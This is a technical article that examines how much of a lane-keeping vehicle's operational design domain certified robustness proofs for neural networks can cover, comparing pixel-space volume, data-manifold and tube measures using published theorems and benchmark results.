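# Measuring how much of a driving domain certified robustness regions cover

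## What a robustness certificate covers and what a driving domain is

Certified robustness research uses mathematical proof to show that small changes to a neural network's input cannot move its output past a stated limit. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the program does well on example data. Researchers turned to proofs because a small, deliberately chosen change to an image can make a well-trained network give the wrong answer, and testing can try only finitely many changes. A certificate is a proof that the output stays within the limit for every input in a stated set, usually all the images close to one particular image.

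Driving functions such as lane keeping use neural networks to turn camera images into steering commands. They have to work on all the roads and in all the weather they are designed for. That set of situations is far larger than the neighborhood of a single image that one certificate covers. Coverage is the share of the set that the certificates reach.

### Images as points, and the property to prove

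A network receives a colour image as a list of numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. An image with v pixels is therefore a point in a space with 3v axes, and all possible images together fill a box, which Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) write as ([0,1]³)ᵛ in *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*. The 32-by-32-pixel images used in much of the research have 3,072 coordinates. In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) trained a small lane-keeping network on a highway in a driving simulator. Its input is a crop of 84 by 28 pixels, which has 7,056 coordinates.

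The usual property to prove is local robustness. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, state it for a classifier, a network f that gives one score to each possible class and picks the class with the highest score. Around an image x, with a radius r, the property is:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, class(f(x′)) = class(f(x))

The double bars stand for distance. The formula requires only that the class stay the same, so a network that takes a stop sign for a speed limit can be robustly wrong. (Certified accuracy, a common score, therefore counts only the images that the network also classifies correctly.)

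A steering network returns a number instead of a class, and demanding that the number never change at all would be pointless. The counterpart allows a tolerance τ:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ τ

The tolerance τ has to come from the vehicle. Ghalan and colleagues take a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 2.164 m wide, which leaves 0.668 m on either side. A constant steering error δ that lasts T seconds pushes a car with wheelbase L and speed v sideways by about v²T²δ/(2L). They set that drift equal to 0.668 m, with v = 8.94 m/s (20 mph), L = 3.005 m and T = 1.85 s, and get a tolerance of 0.0120 of the full steering range, or 0.84 degrees. They fitted T to the steering bias at which simulated laps began to leave the lane, so the tolerance depends partly on observation. It also falls with the square of speed. At 60 km/h, the same formula and T give about 0.0035, so a proof that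 suffices at 20 mph may be useless on a motorway. Ghalan and colleagues apply the tolerance to the steering error averaged along the road, because a test on the single worst image rejected networks that drove cleanly.

### Two distances

Whether a changed image is within radius r of the original depends on how we measure distance. For example, if we change a grey image of three pixels from x = (0.50, 0.20, 0.80) to x′ = (0.53, 0.16, 0.80), the pixel values differ by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.

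The maximum-change distance, written L∞, is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.04. The Euclidean distance, or L2, is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(0.03² + 0.04² + 0²) = 0.05. A ball of radius 0.04 therefore contains the copy under L∞ but not under L2. The three-pixel images within a maximum change of 0.04 form a cube with sides of 0.08, while those within a Euclidean distance of 0.04 form a round ball that just touches the cube's faces.

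In three dimensions the gap is modest, since a corner of the cube lies 0.04 × √3 ≈ 0.07 from the centre. With n coordinates the factor is √n, which is 84 for the lane-keeping network's 7,056 coordinates. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the distance measure is known. Much of the verification work on images uses the maximum-change distance, often with radii such as 2/255, which lets every value shift by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in a digital picture.

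### What a verifier returns

A verifier takes a network's trained weights, a set of inputs and a property. Most leading verifiers rely on bound propagation. They start with the range of each input coordinate, compute a range that must contain the values of the first layer of neurons, and continue layer by layer to the output. If the final range satisfies the property, the verifier has a certificate.

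The computed ranges may be too wide. Suppose a network has one input between 0.4 and 0.6, two inner neurons that both copy it, and an output that subtracts one copy from the other. The true output is always 0, but a program that tracks only ranges computes an output between −0.2 and 0.2, which fails a tolerance of 0.1. Cutting the input range into four equal pieces narrows each result to between −0.05 and 0.05, which is within the tolerance. Real verifiers track linear relations between neurons and would handle this example correctly, but they have to make similar approximations for neurons that can switch between off and on. Ghalan and colleagues had this problem with four pieces, when one of their bounds came out at 1.07 times the tolerance, and they settled on sixteen. Their input set had only one varying quantity per image, so cutting it took little compute. Cutting thousands of pixel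 ranges this way is infeasible, so for full balls the programs mostly split on whether individual neurons are on or off, and each split can double the number of cases.

So the programs need a time limit, and each question can end in a proof, a counterexample (a concrete input that breaks the property) or no decision. The competition reported in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) awards ten points for a proof or a counterexample and none for a timeout or "unknown", and it deducts 150 for a wrong answer. On 200 questions about networks that sort small pictures into 100 classes, the winning program proved 127, refuted 33 and left 40 undecided. Those questions were harder than average, because the proposers had already removed the images that a simple method could certify. In a broader sample from the same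 report, 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six networks timed out, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each.

An undecided image may well be robust. For one of the six networks, the program certified 60.28% of the test images and left 14.33% undecided, so the true share lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. A certified region is the union of all the sets for which a proof exists. It therefore underestimates the region where the property holds, and more computing time can enlarge it without changing the network. This assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. One competition entry, SobolBox, can report that a property holds based on sampled inputs. Its author describes this as unsound, and a region built from such answers could be too large.

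A certificate also applies to only one set of weights. Le and Cao trained ten networks that differed only in their random training seed to recognise handwritten digits. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At a maximum change of 0.007, the verifier could certify an average of 54.3% of 100 test images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across the networks. Ten networks and 100 images give only a rough estimate of that spread, but it is wide enough that one network's certified share is not a reliable estimate for a retrained network.

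### The operational design domain

The SAE J3016 standard on levels of driving automation defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for. These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. According to a European Union text on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, an assistance system supports a driver who keeps watch, whereas an automated system must by definition manage all the situations one can reasonably expect within its ODD without further help from the driver.

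Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, finds the SAE wording too vague to compute with and redefines the terms using sets. The method starts with a list of the attributes that describe a driving situation and the values each can take. All combinations of these values form the operational domain, which represents the world in which vehicles drive. He argues that the attribute list in the standard ISO 34503 describes this larger set, despite the standard's name. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of the operational domain that satisfies a list of statements. His example has three: the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is at most 60 km/h. With three road types and a yes-or-no value for pedestrians, there are six combinations, and only one satisfies the first two statements. Speed is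 continuous, so adding it makes the number of combinations infinite.

Actual lane-keeping rules look much the same. UN Regulation No. 157 covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which steer and control speed in a lane without constant help from the driver. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Its text, from the UN's regional commission for Europe (UNECE), permits activation on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. The original version limited speed to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a tracker page for vehicle rules, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum has since adopted an amendment that raises the limit to 130 km/h.

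Shakeri's three statements don't mention the weather. Under what he calls the permissive assumption, a specification that omits an attribute allows all of its values, so the domain includes every density of fog. A designer who forgets to mention fog therefore enlarges the domain, which lowers any coverage figure for it.

### Pixels on one side, roads on the other

A certificate concerns pixel values. The ODD concerns roads, traffic, speed and weather, and no simple rule converts one into the other.

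Widening the balls to include changes in weather does not work. Ghalan and colleagues point out that a ball big enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form. For example, a flat mid-grey picture, with every value at 0.5, differs from every possible image by at most 0.5 in any value. If images of a left-hand bend and a right-hand bend each had a certificate of radius 0.5, the steering on flat grey would have to be within τ of the steering for both bends. The steering commands for the two bends could then differ by at most 2τ, or 0.024 of the full range, so the car could hardly turn.

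Conversely, small physical movements make large pixel changes wherever a bright lane marking meets dark asphalt. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark that converts camera movements inside a room into pixel ranges. Those movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, while the lane-keeping car above has 668 mm of clearance on either side.

The difficulty comes from the camera. The same competition has a benchmark on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, using five numbers that describe the aircraft's state. A verifier can take ranges of those numbers directly, and the best programs settled all 186 questions, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Another benchmark, on control systems with two to six state variables, uses the entire bounded state space as the input set, so a single proof can cover the whole domain. Three programs answered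 all twelve of its questions.

### Coverage as a ratio

Write D for the domain, C for the certified region and w for a way of assigning weight to a set. Then

coverage = w(C ∩ D) / w(D)

where C ∩ D is the part of the certified region that lies inside the domain. Both have to be sets of the same kind of thing, so one must first either describe the domain in pixels or carry the certificates over to road conditions.

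The formula doesn't specify which region counts as certified, which domain goes into the denominator, or how to weight the domain's parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane-keeping domain has four cells, and that a car spends 60% of its hours in clear daylight, 30% in clear nights, 7% in daytime fog and 3% in fog at night. A verifier has certified every image in the clear-daylight cell, but only a small ball around one image in daytime fog. With the same network and proofs, coverage depends on how it is calculated. If only fully certified cells count, coverage is 25% when cells are weighted equally and 60% when they are weighted by hours. If the one foggy image is enough to certify its cell, the figures are 50% and 67%. If the domain is restricted to daytime and only fully certified cells count, they are 50% and 90%.

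Volume is also a weighting, one that gives every image equal weight. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen compute the volume of a set of images as the probability that an image drawn uniformly from the whole box falls inside the set. A picture of random static therefore counts as much as a picture of a road.

The following sections change these choices one at a time, starting with the whole pixel box as the domain and volume as the weight.

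## The share of pixel space that certified balls fill

Certified balls cover almost nothing if the domain is the whole pixel cube and every point has equal weight. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, a master's thesis at ETH Zürich whose main example is an aircraft's view of a runway, considers a ball that lets each coordinate change by up to 0.1. This ball fills (1/5)^d of a cube with d coordinates, a share that "quickly approaches 0 as d grows large". Partly for this reason, and partly because the proofs take so much computing time, Valentin advises against requiring formal robustness proofs for approval at this time. The arithmetic is correct, but its relevance to roads is much less clear.

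### From one ball to 50,000

Under the maximum-change distance, a ball of radius r is a box with sides of length 2r, or less where it would run past 0 or 1 and the cube ends. Its volume is the product of its side lengths, and the cube has volume 1, so

share of the cube ≤ (2r)^d

A 32-by-32 colour image has d = 3,072 coordinates. A ball of radius 8/255 spans 2r = 16/255 ≈ 0.0627 of each coordinate's range. It would fill 6.3% of the cube in one dimension, 0.39% in two and 0.025% in three. In all 3,072 dimensions, the base-10 logarithm of the fraction is 3,072 × log₁₀(0.0627) ≈ −3,694, so one ball fills about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ of the cube.

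Certified balls around 50,000 images fill at most about 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ of pixel space, which is the total if no two overlap. Using a trillion images would raise the exponent by only about seven.

Euclidean balls need a different formula:

volume = π^(d/2) · r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions; for a whole number k, Γ(k + 1) = k!. With d = 2 the formula reduces to πr². A ball of radius 0.5 in the centre of the cube just touches every face, and it fills 79% of the square in two dimensions, 52% of the cube in three and 0.25% in ten. With 3,072 coordinates, π^1536 is about 10⁷⁶⁴, 0.5^3072 is about 10⁻⁹²⁵, and 1,536! is about 10⁴²²⁹, so the ball fills about 10⁻⁴³⁹⁰ of the cube.

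These numbers result from the high dimension of pixel space, and the same kind of ball can cover a much larger share of a space with few dimensions. For example, 3,125 boxes with sides of 0.2 fill a five-dimensional unit cube. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at one encounter type in ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and found that balls around three reference points covered 4.23% of the region where the network advises a weak left turn. They still describe ball specifications in general as covering "a tiny convex region" of the input data.

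### The same road, a different exponent

The exponent also depends on choices unrelated to the road or the network, such as whether to measure volume or count digital pictures. Each coordinate of a digital picture has 256 levels, and a radius of 8/255 reaches 17 of them, the original and eight on either side. Counting pictures therefore gives a share of (17/256)^d, which for 3,072 coordinates is about 10⁷⁶ times the share by volume.

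| Input | Radius (maximum change) | What is counted | Share per ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 colour, d = 3,072 | 8/255 | volume | 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ |
| 32×32 colour | 8/255 | 8-bit pictures | 10⁻³⁶¹⁸ |
| 32×32 colour | 2/255 | volume | 10⁻⁵⁵⁴³ |
| 32×32 colour | 2/255 | 8-bit pictures | 10⁻⁵²⁵¹ |
| 84×28 colour, d = 7,056 | 8/255 | volume | 10⁻⁸⁴⁸⁴ |
| 84×28 grey, d = 2,352 | 8/255 | volume | 10⁻²⁸²⁸ |

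The last two rows use the crop size of the simulated lane-keeping network that Ghalan and colleagues trained. If they had fed it the same view in greyscale, a ball of the same radius would fill a share of pixel space more than 5,600 orders of magnitude larger, even though the same lane markings would be in the same places.

The share of pixel space that a certified ball fills can shrink drastically while robustness stays the same. Suppose a verifier has certified a radius of 0.1 around a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 grey pixels. We then replace every pixel with a 2-by-2 block of identical pixels, and average each block before passing the image to the network. If no value in the enlarged image moves by more than 0.1, no average does either, so the certified radius is still 0.1. But the ball's share of pixel space falls from about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸ to 10⁻²¹⁹².

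Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, use the same enlarged digits to argue that the number of pixels does not in itself make images easy to attack. In the ICLR version (2019), they prove that doubling the side of the picture exactly doubles the Euclidean distance at which every possible classifier becomes vulnerable. The length of a typical image, as a vector, also doubles, so the distance stays the same relative to the image's length.

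Real photographs are less tidy. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs of vegetable seeds to four sizes, trained networks at each size and attacked them. For one network that had trained on attacked images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the pictures fell about thirtyfold between 64 and 400 pixels a side. That looks like a large loss of robustness. Converted to Euclidean distance, though, it is 2.9 at the smallest size and 3.2 at the largest, with a dip to 1.8 at 128 pixels. Over the same range the volume share of a Euclidean ball of radius 3 drops from about 10⁻¹¹⁷⁰⁰ to about 10⁻⁸³⁹⁰⁰⁰. (These are attack results, so they give only an upper limit on what a verifier could certify.)

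### Why more balls or bigger balls do not help

Filling the 3,072-coordinate cube with balls of radius 8/255 would take at least 10³⁶⁹⁴ of them. Using larger balls is a problem because the flat grey picture lies close to images that need different answers. A single ball that fills 1% of the cube needs sides of 0.9985, and so a radius of about 0.4993. If that ball were centred on mid-grey, every 8-bit picture with no value of 0 or 255 would have to get the same answer.

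Experiments on text give similar results with far fewer dimensions. Programs that classify sentences often first turn each sentence into a few hundred numbers, and a verifier can work on those. In *Why Robust Natural Language Understanding is a Challenge*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2022) drew boxes around groups of similar sentences in a space of 384 numbers and failed to certify any of the boxes. The largest radius they could certify around single sentences was 0.001. They reported a volume of 6.62 × 10⁻³²⁰ for the boxes and 1.02 × 10⁻¹¹⁴⁹ for the balls. The formula above gives about 10⁻¹⁰³⁶ for one such ball, so they may have counted side lengths differently, but either way the balls are more than 700 orders of magnitude smaller than the boxes. When they compressed the space to 30 numbers, they certified two small boxes, holding six and three sentences that differed by little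 more than a typing error.

*NLP Verification* (2024) reports the same pattern on two sets of sentences. The verifier proved 88.67% and 97.86% of the boxes with a radius of 0.005 around single sentences. With a radius of 0.05, it proved none in one set and 5% in the other. For boxes around whole clusters, it proved at most 4.08%.

These are failures of particular networks and programs, and better ones might do better. Shafahi and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every classifier. Their theorem for the cube, in Euclidean distance, runs as follows. Take m classes of images, each spread over [0,1]ⁿ with a bounded density, and let U be the highest value that the density of class c reaches. Take any classifier that divides the cube among the classes and assigns at most half of its volume to c. Draw an image at random from class c. Then, with probability at least

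1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

the classifier gets the image wrong, or some image within distance ε of it receives a label other than c. The 2018 text prints −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues rederived the bound from the proof and corrected it to −πε², the form used here.

The proof uses a fact about high-dimensional cubes. If a set fills at least half of the cube, then the set together with all points within ε of it fills at least 1 − exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube, whatever the set's shape. The points that the classifier does not assign to c form such a set. An image of class c is safe only if it lies outside the enlarged set, so the safe images fit into the small remainder. Multiplying the remainder's volume by U allows for a class whose images are concentrated there.

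For the volume measure, U is 1. If two classes split the cube evenly, the points around which a Euclidean ball of radius ε could be certified make up at most 29% of the cube for ε = 0.5, 1.4% for ε = 1, and less than one part in a million for ε = 2. Over 3,072 coordinates, a distance of 2 amounts to a typical change of about nine brightness steps per value. An uneven split raises these limits, but they still fall quickly as ε grows. If one class takes 10% and the other 90%, a sharper form of the same inequality allows about 11% at ε = 1 and 0.01% at ε = 2. So most points in the cube can have certified balls of radius 2 only if one class takes nearly all of the cube.

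The same reasoning applies to a steering network. Let m be the median steering command over the cube, so the network outputs m or less on at least half of all images. If it outputs more than m + τ on an image within ε of that half, the image cannot have a certificate with tolerance τ. The same holds on the other side of the median. At ε = 1, all but 1.4% of the cube either lacks a certified ball or gets a command within τ of m. With the tolerance of 0.84 degrees from the lane-keeping example, a network that had such balls nearly everywhere would give almost the same command on nearly every image in the cube.

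The theorem limits only where the centres of certified balls can lie, and the balls extend beyond their centres. It also restricts almost nothing under the maximum-change distance, as Shafahi and colleagues point out. A classifier that uses only one coordinate, and outputs "left" if its value is below 0.5 and "right" otherwise, shows both problems. Under the maximum-change distance with r = 8/255, every image whose chosen value is more than 8/255 from 0.5 has a valid ball. These images make up 94% of the cube, and the union of their balls covers everything except the dividing line.

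So a network could in principle reach coverage near 100% of pixel space by ignoring most of its input. This matters because some researchers use volume as a score. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a method that projects the image onto fewer directions before certifying it, so the certified region extends without limit along the discarded directions. To get a finite number, the paper measures only the part of the region inside the cube. If a network kept only 100 of 3,072 pixel values, a ball of radius 8/255 in those values would fill 10⁻¹²⁰ of the cube, compared with 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴ for a ball of that radius in all 3,072. The larger fraction may reflect real robustness to changes in the discarded values, but it doesn't mean the region covers any more roads.

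### What fills the rest of the cube

Measuring coverage as a share of the cube makes sense only if its points are inputs the network could encounter. Nearly all of the cube is random static, which no working camera on a car records. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts images with text by stating that in computer vision "every point in that space corresponds to a valid image". This is true in the formal sense that a screen can display any list of pixel values.

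In a footnote, Valentin raises the objection that the set on which real data lie also becomes exponentially small as the dimension grows, so the share of it that certified balls cover may not shrink as fast as their share of pixel space. He knew of no study that had tested this.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues have since measured part of it. They took three collections of images (seeds, food, and pictures made by image generators), added rotated, cropped and filtered copies to each, and computed the volume of a box around all the images in a collection, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They express the volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of coordinates. At 32 by 32 pixels, λ for the whole collection was 0.43 for seeds, 0.65 for food and 1.17 for generated pictures. The box around the food pictures fills about 10⁻⁸⁶⁷ of the volume of the cube. At 96 by 96 pixels,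 λ was 1.86 and the share about 10⁻²²³³⁴.

If someone certified every image in the food box, including the many points in it that look like nothing edible, the certified regions would cover 10⁻⁸⁶⁷ of the cube. On any scale a safety engineer could use, both this perfect result and a useless one would round to zero. The estimate is rough because new photographs would fall outside a box fitted to a finite sample, the altered copies served mainly to make the calculation possible, and none of the collections shows roads. But the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were off by a few hundred orders of magnitude.

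The same measurement also greatly weakens Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for real images. A class confined to a box of volume e^(−λn) has a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so U grows at least as fast as the exponential term shrinks. For the seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, with an average λ of 0.80 per class, the bound rises above zero only once the mean squared change reaches about 0.25. A change that large moves a typical value by half its range, enough to turn any picture flat grey. Successful attacks in practice needed mean squared changes of only about 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the theory is not enough to determine whether robust classifiers exist for natural images. They cite work by Pal and colleagues showing that a robust classifier requires at least one class to be confined in this way, and that confinement suffices only if the classes also lie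 far enough apart, which nobody can check for real photographs.

Shafahi and colleagues similarly call the question in the title of *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the distance measure. They also describe an option that suits driving, which is to let the classifier answer "don't know". It could then leave almost the entire cube unlabelled and give real answers only in a tiny region around road images. An attacker could still push a road image into the "don't know" region, so the classifier could still fail, but by abstaining rather than giving a wrong label.

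Volume is also a misleading measure when a certified region fills nearly all of a domain. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but a search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. By comparison, the closest two among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The errors take up a tiny part of the sphere but lie near almost every point on it. If a certified region left out one part in ten million of a domain, the missing part could be just as close to ordinary inputs.

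The volume argument does refute the claim that certificates around test images cover "the input space", meaning all inputs a network can receive. The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, which is guidance for people who build safety arguments, states more modestly that such guarantees hold "only for small regions around individual points". That wording is safer because it doesn't depend on resolution or bit depth.

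The argument leaves open how much of the road imagery the certificates reach. Measuring that share requires defining the set of images a car's camera could produce, which no one has done. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that network designers want to know about all "relevant" balls, that the term has no formal definition, and that balls around a test set usually stand in for them. Measuring against a region smaller than all of pixel space doesn't guarantee a large share. One ball of radius 8/255 fills at most 10⁻²⁸²⁷ of the box around the food pictures, although most of that box is not photographs. A better measure would describe realistic images as a thin set with far fewer dimensions than pixels, and ask how much of that set, and of the tube around it, the balls can reach.

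## Coverage of the realistic images within pixel space

Researchers usually assume that realistic images form a data manifold, a smooth set inside pixel space with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. The surface of a ball, for example, is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. If a car drives on an empty, straight road in constant light and only its sideways position and heading vary, its camera images also form a two-dimensional surface, even though each image from the simulated lane-keeping crop has d = 7,056 coordinates. The intrinsic dimension k is the number of independent directions along the manifold, here 2. The codimension d − k is the number of independent directions that lead off it, here 7,054.

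Coverage can then mean covering the manifold, so that every realistic image lies in some certified ball. It can also mean covering the tube, which contains every image within a distance ε of a realistic one, including realistic images altered by noise or an attack. The tube is d-dimensional, however thin it is, so it has a volume in pixel space. The manifold has zero volume there, so its size is measured as a k-dimensional volume, such as the length of a curve or the area of a surface.

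Balls can cover the whole manifold but miss almost all of the tube around it. For example, identical beads touching one another along a thin, straight wire cover the wire completely, but fill only two thirds of the cylinder of the same radius around it. In 3,072 dimensions, the same arrangement fills only 2.3% of the tube. The wire is one-dimensional, and each further dimension of the manifold lowers the share.

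### The bound on the tube

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, prove a general version of this, their Theorem 5. It concerns a k-dimensional manifold of finite k-dimensional volume V, and N balls of radius ε whose centres lie on it. Distances are Euclidean, and the tube has the same radius ε as the balls. That radius must not exceed the distance from the manifold to its medial axis, which is the set of points that have two or more nearest points on the manifold. For a circle the medial axis is the centre, so ε can be at most the circle's radius. Then

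vol(balls) / vol(tube) ≤ [π^(k/2) · Γ((d−k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1)] · N · εᵏ / V

The proof bounds the numerator from above and the denominator from below. The balls together have at most N times the volume of one ball, with equality if none overlap. The bound for the tube comes from placing a (d−k)-dimensional ball of radius ε at each point of the manifold, at right angles to it, like a disc threaded on a wire. Adding up the volumes of these discs over the manifold gives at least V times the volume of one disc. Dividing the first bound by the second gives the formula.

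For large codimension the square bracket is close to (2π/(d−k))^(k/2), so with a fixed number of balls the share tends to zero as the codimension grows. If k is 20, doubling the codimension divides the bound by about 1,000. The share of the pixel cube falls far faster, shrinking by a constant factor with every added coordinate.

### A worked example with 20 dimensions

Take a flat manifold, a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, inside a pixel space of 3,072 coordinates. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell place the centres on a regular grid. The points farthest from the grid are the middles of its cells, at a distance of √k/2 times the spacing. To bring every point within 0.5 of a centre, the spacing must be 1/√20 ≈ 0.224, and the grid has

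(√20 × 1 / (2 × 0.5))²⁰ = 20¹⁰ ≈ 10¹³ points

(The spacing doesn't divide the side evenly. Rounding up to five points per axis gives 5²⁰, about ten times as many.) Balls of radius 0.5 around these points cover the manifold completely. Their share of the tube of radius 0.5 is at most

π¹⁰ × 5¹⁰ / (1,527 × 1,528 × … × 1,536) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰

The side length and the radius cancel out of this share, but the number of balls depends heavily on both. With sides of length 10, the grid needs about 10³³ points. The grid also uses more balls than necessary. A ball of radius 0.5 covers at most 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of a 20-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, so any arrangement needs at least about 40 million balls to cover that cube. An arrangement with fewer balls than the grid would cover an even smaller share of the tube.

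The number of balls determines whether covering the manifold is feasible. At one second per proof, 10¹³ proofs would take one machine more than 300,000 years. The share of the tube that the balls cover shows how much would remain unproved afterward. Every realistic image would have a certificate, but almost no randomly chosen image at a distance of about 0.5 from a realistic one would.

Theorem 6 gives a lower bound on the number of balls needed to cover the tube. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell state it for a radius of 1, but the same volume comparison works for any radius. In the example, covering the tube takes at least 8 × 10³² balls of radius 0.5, wherever their centres lie. If the centres have to lie on the flat manifold, no finite number is enough, because a point at a distance of exactly 0.5 from the manifold belongs only to the ball centred at the nearest point on the manifold.

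That last point also shows why 10⁻²⁰ sounds worse than it is. The volume of a tube around a flat manifold grows as ε^(d−k), here with an exponent of 3,052, so the inner 99% of the radius holds only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume. Nearly all of the tube is a skin where the balls are at their narrowest. Balls somewhat larger than the tube avoid the problem. An image at height ε above the flat manifold, whose foot lies at a distance δ from the nearest centre, is √(ε² + δ²) away from that centre. Balls of radius R therefore cover the whole tube if every point of the manifold has a centre within √(R² − ε²). With R = 0.5 and the same grid construction, the numbers are:

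| Radius of the tube to cover | Balls of radius 0.5 on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0 (the manifold only) | 1.0 × 10¹³ |
| 0.25 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.45 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.495 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.5 | no finite number |

Covering a tube of half the certified radius takes about 18 times as many balls as covering the manifold alone, which is still far fewer than the minimum of 8 × 10³² for the full tube. The inner tube makes up only about 10⁻⁹¹⁹ of the full tube's volume, so volume is as poor a measure of coverage here as it was for the pixel cube. It would be more useful to state that every image within a given distance of a realistic one lies in some certified ball. The general rule for curved manifolds is stricter. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show in their Theorem 3 that every point on the manifold must lie within R − ε of a centre. For a tube of half the certified radius, that means halving the grid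 spacing, which multiplies the number of balls by 2²⁰, or about a million.

### Manifold or tube for a driving function

The manifold is the right target if only natural variation matters, such as changes in the car's position, the light and other traffic. But camera noise pushes every recorded image slightly off the manifold. If noise typically changes each of the 3,072 values by one brightness step out of 255, the Euclidean distance from the manifold is about √3,052/255 ≈ 0.22. In the example, balls of radius 0.5 can still cover such images if the grid has eight times as many points. Noise of two steps moves the image by 0.43 and requires about a million times as many balls as the noise-free case, or 10¹⁹. With noise of two and a half steps, the typical image lies outside every ball. The tube is therefore the right target when noise is strong compared with the certified radius or when someone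 may tamper with the pixels.

A photo of a road sign with a sticker on it falls between the two cases. It belongs to the manifold of everything a camera could see, but probably not to a manifold inferred from ordinary road pictures.

Neglecting the tube is risky because networks can behave strangely just off the manifold. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) repeatedly started from random static and adjusted it until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied in about 10. A nearest-neighbour method gave at least 500 dimensions for the classifier's images and about 20 for the photographs. Across 18 networks, those whose confident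 regions had fewer dimensions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust networks' regions had far more dimensions than the photographs. Because every search began from different static, the measurement shows how widely confident inputs are scattered, but not that they fill a solid region. The results are also for classifiers, and steering networks may differ.

The tube's shape also depends on the distance measure. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell construct two classes that lie on concentric spheres in d dimensions. The boundary that is safest under the maximum-change distance comes close to the inner sphere in Euclidean distance, with a gap that shrinks roughly as 1/√d. They cite tests in which a network trained against maximum-change attacks kept only 35% accuracy under Euclidean ones. Full coverage of the tube in one distance is therefore no evidence that the tube in the other is covered.

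*Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2019) instead replaces the ball around each training image with the image's Voronoi cell, which contains all points nearer to that image than to any other training image. When the images lie densely on the manifold, these cells extend farther off it than balls do. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image needs far fewer images than one that is only guaranteed correct inside balls. For a pair of flat manifolds, the ball-based classifier needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many images, or 1,024 times as many for k = 20.

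Khoury and Hadfield-Menell use the cells for training and prove nothing about the trained network. A verifier could in principle take a cell as its input set, because the cell's faces are flat. But together the cells of all training images fill the whole of pixel space, including static. A classifier certified on every cell would have to agree with the nearest-image rule everywhere, which is much more than a driving function needs. A more sensible target would be the part of each cell that lies inside the tube.

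### Measured dimensions of image collections

Everything above depends on k, and k comes from estimates. The commonest method uses distances between neighbouring images. On a k-dimensional manifold, the number of neighbours within a distance t grows as tᵏ, so in high dimensions an image's nearest neighbours all lie at nearly the same distance. If T₁ to Tₘ are the distances to the m nearest neighbours, the estimate at that image is

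k ≈ 1 / average of ln(Tₘ/Tⱼ), for j from 1 to m − 1

Distances of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 give a dimension of 12.8. Distances of 0.50, 0.80 and 1.00 give 2.2.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to standard image collections. Depending on the number of neighbours, they estimated a dimension of 7 to 13 for handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 coordinates. They then tested the method on pictures from an image generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The dimension of these pictures cannot exceed the number of inputs left free. With 10 free inputs, the estimates for one dog breed settled around 10. With 64 they ranged from 20 to 32, and with 128 the range was practically the same.

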